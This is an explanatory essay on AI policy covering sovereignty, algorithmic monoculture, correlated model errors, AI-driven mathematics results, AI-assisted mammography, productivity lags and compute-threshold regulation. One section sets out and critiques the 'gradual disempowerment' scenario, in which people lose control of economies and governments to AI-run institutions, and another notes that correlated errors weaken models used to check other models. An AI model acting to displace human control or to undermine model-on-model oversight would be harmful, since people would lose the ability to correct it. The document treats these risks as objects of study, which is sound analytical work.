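Many governments already wanted more control over AI before June, which they usually called sovereignty. *Locked in*, published in November by the British think tank IPPR, describes two camps in the United Kingdom. One would accept dependence on American models and negotiate the best terms available. The other would spread Britain's reliance over more countries and build technology that others need in return. IPPR doubts that Britain could control a chokepoint alone and recommends pooling capabilities with other middle-sized powers.

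Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, objects to asking whether a country has control at all. Control comes in degrees, and an economist would ask in which parts of the chain, and for which uses, it is worth the price. Allas, who trained as an engineer before becoming an economist, also thinks that people underestimate how many substitutes exist, and describes four kinds:

- A similar product may do. Madagascar grows about 80% of the world's natural vanilla, but most vanilla flavour is already synthetic.
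- Another process may lead to the same product. Manufacturers can make titanium dioxide, the pigment in white paint, by two different industrial routes.
- Older technology may be good enough. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, ships can still use radio beacons or the stars.
- A country can rebuild an industry it has lost, though this may cost a great deal and take years.

Allas compares sovereignty to insurance. The most a country should pay each year is roughly

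p × (L₀ − L₁) + B

where p is the yearly probability of losing the supply, L₀ is the damage if the country has made no preparations, L₁ is the damage if it has, and B is the benefit that comes even in normal years, such as skills and bargaining power.

As an invented example, suppose a country has a 5% chance each year of losing access to American models for several months, which would cost it $10 billion. Keeping downloaded models ready on its own machines would reduce the damage to $2 billion. Leaving B aside, that is worth up to 0.05 × $8 billion, or $400 million a year. Developing a leading model of its own would reduce the damage further, to $0.5 billion, but that improvement is worth only another $75 million a year, far less than a leading developer costs. Keeping downloaded models ready is therefore the better investment unless B is very large.

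This way of thinking seems right, but the claim that substitutes usually exist holds much better for some parts of the AI chain than for others. It is strongest for models. Several companies make good ones, and a user can download an open-weight model and keep it, so no government can switch it off remotely. Open-weight models lag the best closed ones by a few months, and the user has to pay for the machines to run them. The claim is weakest for advanced chips and memory. Allas cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding that other supplier countries exist for three quarters of trade that is concentrated in a few sources, but TSMC's most advanced chips may well fall in the remaining quarter.

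A substitute available to one buyer may not be available to all buyers at once. If Britain alone lost its potash, it could buy from other producers. But when every AI company wants more memory, the factories run at full capacity, and CNAS reports that some extra capacity is unavailable at any price. That leaves only Allas's fourth kind of substitute, rebuilding from scratch, which takes years.

There are also reasons to pay more than the formula suggests. People buy household insurance even though the premiums exceed their expected losses, because a fire could ruin them, and a government may take the same view of its air defences. Preparation might also lower p, since there is less to gain from cutting off a country that can manage without.

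Any such insurance has to match the danger. A domestic data centre gives a government power over the site and its operator but, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede, not automatically over the models that run there. If a British data centre had been running Fable 5 for Anthropic in June, British users would still have lost the model. A tested open-weight model on the same machines would have let those users keep working, though with somewhat worse answers. However, that model would give little protection against a shortage of new chips, because every extra user would require more chips.

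Almost no country can become completely self-sufficient. Rhodium Group considers China the only one with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and South Korean memory. That gives its allies some leverage, but using it would hurt them as well. If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines, it would lose the income at once, while American companies could keep running the chips they already had.

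## Risks that appear only when many systems are considered together

Suppose that five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants, and that everyone applies to all five. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, the chance that a creditworthy person gets five rejections is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model, and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is one in ten. An auditor who examined any one of the lenders would find a 10% error rate in both cases.

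We can't tell from the five audits what share of people are unable to borrow anywhere. With five error rates of 10%, it could be anything from zero to 10%, much as Robinson's census totals were compatible with a huge range of literacy figures. To find the true share, auditors would have to follow the same applicants across all five lenders.

If 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 10% of them, there will be about 50,000 wrongful rejections whether or not the lenders share a model. If the lenders' errors are independent, those rejections fall on about 41,000 people, almost all of whom can borrow from another of the five. If the lenders share a model, all five reject the same 10,000 people, who then can't borrow from any of them. Researchers call this reliance on a shared model algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single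 crop that one disease can destroy.

### When a better algorithm makes hiring worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can do damage even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself, with some errors, or uses an algorithm that makes fewer errors but gives every firm that uses it the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

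The proof assumes two conditions. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that the firm choosing second does better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose to use, even though they would have hired better people on average if neither had used it.

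An invented example shows how this can happen. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 60% of the time. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.50 for the firms and 0.46 for the algorithm. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

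| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it and get 6.18 each, although they could have had 6.21. When the firms share a list, the one that chooses second usually has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own list, it might hire a good candidate whom the first firm underrated.

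The loss here is only about half of one per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on such losses and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models. But a small average loss can still include a large loss for a few people.

### How often real systems fail together

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for overlapping failures in commercial products that recognize spoken commands, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. It used results from 2020 to 2022 on 11 data sets, each with three competing products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On every data set, all three products failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

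On a set of 2,000 spoken digits, for example, the products' error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If the errors were independent, all three would fail on

0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 ≈ 2.7%

of the recordings. They actually failed together on 12.9%, nearly five times as many.

Improving one product did little for the texts that every product got wrong. When Amazon's sentiment program got better on one data set, it fixed 78 of these texts but began to fail on 78 others that both rivals already got wrong. Only about 10% of all improvements were on examples that both rivals failed, although these made up 27% of the examples a product could have improved on.

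Products can fail together without sharing any software, because some cases are harder than others. Toups and colleagues could fit their data by assuming that 20% to 30% of examples are two to five times as hard as the average. The same assumption makes a great difference to the five lenders. Suppose a fifth of creditworthy applicants have unusual finances and a 40% chance of rejection at each lender, while everyone else has a 2.5% chance. The average is still 10%, but the chance of five rejections is now

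0.2 × 0.4⁵ + 0.8 × 0.025⁵ ≈ 0.002

or about one in 490. That is 200 times the original figure, with five entirely separate models. Toups and colleagues considered the values they needed quite extreme, however, so difficulty is probably only part of the explanation.

People also make the same mistakes. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than those of two models. But for patients with the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. For patients with the lightest skin, they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference between skin tones in this respect. Replacing doctors with these models might therefore reduce the overlap in general but leave dark-skinned patients less likely to get a useful second opinion.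 Two models and two doctors are too few to establish how common this is.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models tested on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Some of this overlap must occur because certain wrong answers are more tempting. More worryingly, the overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

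This weakens the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, they overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given too. As with the self-driving car and its operator, multiplying the two error rates would understate the chance that a mistake goes undetected.

### What happens to job applicants

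Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 language models and 60 real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. With language models, about 20% got none. Many of these may have been poor candidates, so the gap doesn't measure error.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to find out where the agreement between models comes from. They gave ten open models 760 vacancies, each with two invented candidates, and varied the apparent race, sex and age of one of them. They tested each model before and after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. Random choices would exclude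 about 1% of candidates. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it.

Most of the increase in agreement about which candidates were better seems legitimate, because the models gave more weight to qualifications after post-training. But post-training also increased bias against older candidates in eight of the ten models. Older candidates were excluded 20.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% for younger ones. An employer who switched to another company's model to avoid this bias would probably get much the same bias.

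The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by how they play online games. The records run from 2018 to 2022 and cover 3.4 million people and 156 employers. The company's software advised against 41.8% of applications. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, and among those who applied for ten, the figure was 4%. If the decisions were independent, these rates would be roughly 3% and about 0.02%.

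Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But an applicant who applied only for plausible positions would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

Bommasani and colleagues think this pattern may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor. They compared it with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, and the rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is less convincing than it looks because the economists made the fictitious résumés about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ a great deal. Independent human recruiters would also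 tend to reject the same weak candidates, and Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicant quality.

The study also found a harm that an auditor would miss by widening the unit of analysis from single positions to all positions together. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold below which American regulators usually become concerned. But when positions were analyzed separately, 10.6% of them had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, by a statistically significant margin.

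### Whether sharing changes how many people lose

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that people who worry about exclusion overlook how many jobs there are. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, because a firm that loses its first choice moves down its list. Separate algorithms can also exclude people, since someone whom every firm ranks second may never get an offer. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, a given person misses out in two of the six possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is a third in both cases.

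This is a strong objection to using the lenders' calculation for hiring, and Kim and colleagues' simulation supports part of it. When each firm had one job to fill, people who got jobs were happiest with them if all the firms used the same model, because favoured applicants could choose from several offers. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chances, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random, so people with little time to apply were at less of a disadvantage.

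Hedden and Raghavan extend the objection to credit because, they argue, lenders have roughly fixed sums to lend. This extension seems weaker, since a lender that finds more good borrowers can often raise more money. The objection doesn't apply to medical diagnosis or speech recognition. One patient's correct diagnosis doesn't prevent another patient from getting one, so if every available product fails on the same patients, more patients go without a correct diagnosis.

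They take more seriously the worry that a shared algorithm stops learning. If it underrates an unusual candidate and no firm hires that person, nobody discovers the mistake. In their simulations, separate algorithms found the best options more reliably than one algorithm of similar quality. A single algorithm that pooled all the information from the separate ones did as well or better, but getting competing firms to share that information may be impractical.

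### Systems that react to one another

The five lenders never influenced one another. Systems that do can go wrong together although each follows a sensible rule. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon asking extraordinary prices for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other's program charged 1.27059 times the first seller's price. Each round of adjustments therefore multiplied the prices by

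0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.27

and the book reached $23.7 million before anybody stepped in. Either program would have looked harmless in a test against a fixed price.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, imagine a similar problem in an electricity grid where AI agents trade power. One danger is herding. Suppose the price is 1 cent too low, and each home battery responds by buying a little more, which raises the next price by 0.001 cents. With 500 batteries, the next price is 0.5 cents too high, the one after is 0.25 cents too low, and the swings die out. With 1,500 batteries, the errors are 1.5 cents, then 2.25, then 3.4, and keep growing. A manufacturer who had tested 500 batteries together would have seen prices settle. Darius and colleagues also describe trading agents that keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

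Older automated systems have caused real harm by interacting with one another. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to a large sale and to one another. Darius and colleagues offer scenarios of such harm from newer AI agents, and they say research on the subject is only beginning.

### Loans that depend on the same customers

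Investors in AI can miss shared risks if they assess each company separately. Suppose a bank lends to a chip supplier, a cloud company and a data centre builder, and each has a 5% chance of defaulting in a given year. If the defaults are independent, the chance that all three default in the same year is one in 8,000. If all three borrowers rely on payments from the same AI developer, that chance could be close to one in 20, even though each borrower's own chance of default is still 5%.

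The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the complexity of AI financing makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others, according to the Reuters report *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Some start-ups spend the money they receive with the same cloud companies that invested in them, so the investment and the revenue can both look healthy while depending on each other.

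Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that AI-related bonds from the biggest cloud companies will more than double this year to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that these companies' total exposure is just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. This is the amount they have borrowed or promised, not a forecast of losses.

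The borrowing and the links exist, but the chain of failures that the Bank fears has not happened. It could happen even if every model worked exactly as its developers promised, because customers might still pay less for the models than investors had expected.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures although no AI system ever rebels. The argument has roughly five steps:

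1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI may come to do most of this work better or more cheaply.
3. Competition puts pressure on companies and countries to make the change, even if they would prefer to keep people in charge.
4. People then lose informal power, such as the power to strike or to refuse an order, and their votes and purchases count for less.
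5. Losses in one area make the others worse, because those who control the wealth can influence politics and culture, until people can no longer reverse the process.

Each AI in this scenario may do exactly what its owner asks, so no test of a model would reveal the problem. An audit of one company wouldn't either, because replacing one company's staff doesn't reduce the bargaining power of the rest of the population.

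Much of the criticism concerns the step from delegating work to losing power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can hand over a great deal of work and still keep the right to decide, the means to replace a system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. They say that each step towards permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have considerable political power because they vote. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that a country where nobody's work was needed would have no workers to protect everyone else.

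Another objection is that obedient and capable AI would help people foresee the danger. Citizens could ask it which laws would protect their influence and how to get them passed. This is a good reason to doubt that people would gradually become powerless without noticing. It is a weaker answer to the third step, since countries in an arms race usually understand their situation and still find it hard to stop.

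The claim of permanence is the hardest to support. States that live on oil revenue need their taxpayers less, and many of them are undemocratic, which fits the first premise. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people's taxes. In June 2026, a letter from one government department was enough to take two leading models offline, which also counts against the idea that control has already been lost. However, the department did not ask the people who used the models, and the argument is about whether ordinary people, as well as officials, keep their influence.

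## When a capable model is enough to produce benefits

The test for a sufficient unit works for benefits as well as harms if Y is a benefit, such as a new proof or an earlier diagnosis. Few benefits come close to passing the test when the unit is the model alone, and the clearest examples of those that do are in mathematics.

### Hundreds of theorems, mostly from one prompt each

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

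In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of them. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing time, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much, OpenAI paid $1,700 to $17,000 per fully solved problem, which is at most a few months' salary for a junior mathematician.

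Mathematics suits a model working alone partly because it needs little from the physical world. A proof is text, so the work is done once a model writes a correct one. The novices in the virology trial, by contrast, could get good advice and still fail at the laboratory bench.

Answers in mathematics are also unusually easy to check. Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A person then needs to read only the definitions and the statement of the theorem. One of the October papers, which proves a result about the zeta function, is 199 pages long, but the theorem's statement in Lean takes nine lines.

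A low success rate is tolerable when a model's answers are easy to check. A mathematician can use a model that fails 94 times in a hundred by checking its answers and keeping the correct ones. A medical chatbot with the same success rate would be worthless, because patients couldn't tell which 6% of its advice to follow.

Someone still has to check that the code states the right theorem. Lean code accompanies 290 of the results, and in about 38 of these it does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code.

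The model also relied on other people's work. Proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that has already passed the same checks. Generations of mathematicians had also turned vague questions into precise ones. These inputs help explain why mathematics benefited before fields that have no such library and few precise questions. They don't explain why one model succeeds where another fails, because they are open to everyone.

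People did more of the work earlier in the year. In February OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had kept their solutions private. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes a rushed effort in which people prompted the model along the way, against the rules. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert reviewers. According to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a newer model solved ten open problems in August for about $2,000 in tokens, but people worked with it to turn the arguments into manuscripts. By October one prompt was usually enough. Whether the model alone is a sufficient unit of analysis can therefore change within months.

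Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about its procedure. He says the system might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, with no value outside fields where answers can be verified. Leech and colleagues also found that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results. The secrecy doesn't affect the proofs' validity, but it makes them weak evidence that a model alone will soon be enough in medicine or management, where a wrong answer may go unnoticed for years.

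### From a proof to something useful

Even in mathematics, the model looks much less sufficient if the benefit sought is a practical application. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports knowing of no direct practical use for any of the October results. Aaronson expects some uses to appear if mathematicians come to understand the new ideas, which almost nobody did in the first days. One result is a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, could not read the paper without help from AI.

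The need to understand the mathematics also limits how much AI speeds up a mathematician's ordinary work. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, reports being about 50% more productive with AI, even though it often does in minutes what used to take hours. A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law explains how both can be true:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

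Here f is the share of the original working time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If s is very large, f/s is close to zero, so an overall speed-up of 1.5 means that f is about a third. Making AI twice as fast at that third would barely change the overall speed-up. But if AI could take over nine tenths of the work, the overall speed-up would approach ten.

The 50% figure is one person's impression, and METR's study of programmers showed that such impressions can be very wrong. But the same arithmetic applies to any job that AI does only part of.

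### A screening procedure in Sweden

Benefits in medicine usually depend on the system around the model. One example is the Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, a commercial AI program scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

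The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines the trial's results with details from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) and the medical reference service epocrates.

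| | AI-supported procedure | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that the AI-supported procedure would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it met that standard. The 12% reduction may be due to chance. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, and chance alone would often produce a gap that big. The evidence for better sensitivity is stronger. If the two procedures were equally sensitive, a difference at least as large as the one in the table would arise only about 3% of the time.

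The new procedure also saved a lot of work. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. If a share d of mammograms gets two readings and the rest get one, the saving compared with reading everything twice is

1 − (1 + d)/2 = (1 − d)/2

A saving of 44% therefore means that about 12% of the mammograms had a second reading.

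All of these results are for a screening procedure, and no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI program alone. Unlike in the other group, radiologists in the AI group had the program's help, but most mammograms also had one fewer reader, so the totals can't separate the effects of these two changes. Losing the second reader may have lowered detection, in which case the program helped more than the totals suggest.

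Another clinic could buy the same program and get very different benefits. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no routine second reading to eliminate, and copying the Swedish procedure would add readings. Radiologists elsewhere might also become complacent about low scores, as Uber's operator did about a car that usually drove well.

The trial's researchers think the findings could justify using AI in screening programmes, particularly where staff are short, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. That seems reasonable for programmes that already use two readers. But the final results came almost five years after the first mammogram, and a hospital buying a newer AI program has to judge whether those results still apply.

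### Why economy-wide gains arrive late

Firms often have to reorganize their work before a new technology pays off. The economic historian Paul David argued this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. He compared computers with electric motors. The first central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

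At first, factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand in line with a central shaft, so owners could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. David linked about half of the 1920s acceleration in manufacturing productivity to the spread of these motors. Someone who studied only the motor could have predicted large gains, but would probably have expected them much too soon.

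Measured productivity can even fall before it rises, tracing a J on a graph. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one product a day. Ten of them stop for a year to redesign the firm's work around AI and train the others. Output falls to 90 products a day, so measured productivity drops by 10%, because the statistics leave out the value of the redesign and training. If the ten then return to their old jobs and everyone makes 1.2 products a day, measured productivity jumps, and the gain seems to have required no investment.

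The three economists estimated that counting this hidden investment for computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. But disappointing productivity figures are little help in testing the theory, because one would expect them both if firms were investing heavily in reorganization and if the technology were not much use.

The latest American figures are also ambiguous. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. That is no sign of an economy-wide surge, though nobody knows what the figure would have been without AI.

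Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to adopt those products, and their spread through society. Methods can improve in months, while the later stages take years. They also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

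That estimate is more than two years old, and use has clearly grown in some jobs. In programming, for example, METR struggled to find people willing to work without AI. But adoption by programmers is a poor guide to adoption in other jobs, because programmers can try a new tool on their own computers and often see within minutes whether the code runs.

Elsewhere, there can be good reasons to delay adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction program made by the health software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital would have been right to wait for outside evidence before using it.

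The political scientist Jeffrey Ding extends this reasoning to national power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that for technologies with very wide uses, the country that spreads them through its whole economy gains most, even if others made the key inventions. Many other accounts of economic rivalry concentrate on which country dominates the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained many more ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine tools across its industries. In the later twentieth century, Japan led in several branches of electronics without overtaking the United States economically, which Ding attributes partly to America's larger supply of people who could put computers to use.

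If Ding is right, a country with slightly worse models but many more people able to apply them could gain more than the leader, provided it had enough chips and electricity to run them. His evidence is a few historical cases, and countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of skills. His argument is also about economic growth over decades, so it is less useful for judging a military or hacking advantage that might matter within a year.

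### Whether AI can do the reorganizing itself

AI can already do some of the work of adapting a firm to use it, such as rewriting old software and drafting procedures, which the electric motor could not do for factories. The delay might therefore be much shorter this time. Ding's argument might also be weaker, because a country would need fewer trained people if AI could help firms adopt it.

Mathematics has an early example. Checking a proof in Lean used to require a specialist to translate it into code, which was slow. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) provides instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. AI has thus made it easier to produce the checks people need before they can rely on AI's proofs.

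Software and research also show signs of progress. Claude Fable 5 saved time in METR's November trial, and agents do a growing share of freelance projects as well as a human. In both studies, however, somebody had already defined the task. In a hospital, managers, nurses and insurers may disagree about what a reorganization should achieve, and no program can check whether the result is correct.

Speeding up one stage can also overload the next, as Anthropic found when its checks on new training tasks fell behind. If a developer with so much AI experience can't keep up, a bank or hospital will probably struggle too.

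Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a hospital needs ten years to reorganize around AI: four for planning and software, and six for trials, permits, building work and agreements with staff. If AI does the planning and software ten times as fast, the reorganization takes 6.4 years, and even if AI did them instantly, it would still take six. People who expect a rapid transformation have to argue that planning and software make up a much larger share of the work than this, or that AI will shorten the rest as well.

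A capable model may produce benefits even if existing organizations don't change, because a new firm can build its work around AI from the start and take customers from older rivals. Similarly, industries that were growing fast and building new factories tended to adopt electricity early. New firms could do this quickly in translation or software, where they need little equipment and customers can switch easily, but opening a rival hospital is much harder.

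The delay will therefore probably shrink most where the product is digital and customers can quickly tell whether it is good. In cancer screening, AI might help researchers recruit patients and analyse the results faster, but they would still have to wait two years to count the interval cancers, unless they found an earlier measure that predicted them reliably.

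## Whether the law should target models, uses or companies

Lawmakers often have to act before evidence like the Swedish trial's arrives, and any law they write needs a test for whom it covers. Lawyers call this test the trigger, and what the law requires of those it covers the duty. For example, a fire code might require sprinklers in every building over 18 metres, where the height is the trigger and installing sprinklers is the duty. Height is easy to measure and tends to go with things that make a fire deadly, though it doesn't cause fires.

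An AI law may apply because of a feature of a model, a use or a company, but impose duties that concern something else. California decides which developers to cover by how much computing power went into one of their models, and requires them to protect employees who report dangers. Someone can therefore disagree with how a law decides whom to cover and still support the duties it imposes.

### Counting the operations in a training run

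The commonest trigger for advanced models is a threshold of training compute. For a language model, a rough estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. A model with a billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, takes about 10²³ operations. With a trillion weights and the same text, it takes about 10²⁶, which would keep 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for a little over three months at 40% of their 16-bit speed.

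*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains why lawmakers like to use training compute as a measure. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply, and others can check the figure. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on the subject in 2023, add that a high threshold exempts small developers because the largest training runs cost so much. Targeting models can also be precise. For example, the June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models left its others in service.

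A compute threshold treats compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and either proxy can be wrong. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from fewer operations. They may also adjust how they account for compute to stay under the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led some customers to split large payments into smaller ones.

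A second condition can keep a threshold from going out of date, but the choice between "or" and "and" matters a lot. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had one version of each kind. In May it covered a model if

C > 10²⁶ **or** the model could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute

and in its final form if

C > 10²⁶ **and** the compute cost more than $100 million.

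The "or" version would have covered efficient models trained with less compute. The "and" version would have exempted large models once computing became cheap. Neither version solves the problem the other addresses. The second problem is coming soon. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful now to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

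### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose basing regulation on the developer instead. As an illustration only, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Their first complaint about compute thresholds is that small reasoning models fall below them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. According to a Microsoft paper, o1-mini has about 100 billion weights, though that may be wrong. By the formula above, training a model of that size on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.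 The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, but that would have had to use nine times as much compute as the rest of training to reach the threshold.

A threshold on training compute does not account for the gains from longer reasoning, like those of s1-32B. A developer could also split one job among dozens of small models.

Training compute is also getting harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing power used to generate synthetic training text, or the repeated part of a run that crashed and restarted. If a model keeps learning after release, every conversation might count as training. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, it is unclear whether a new model built on that design should be covered too. Legislators could answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently, so that a model was covered in one and exempt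 in the other.

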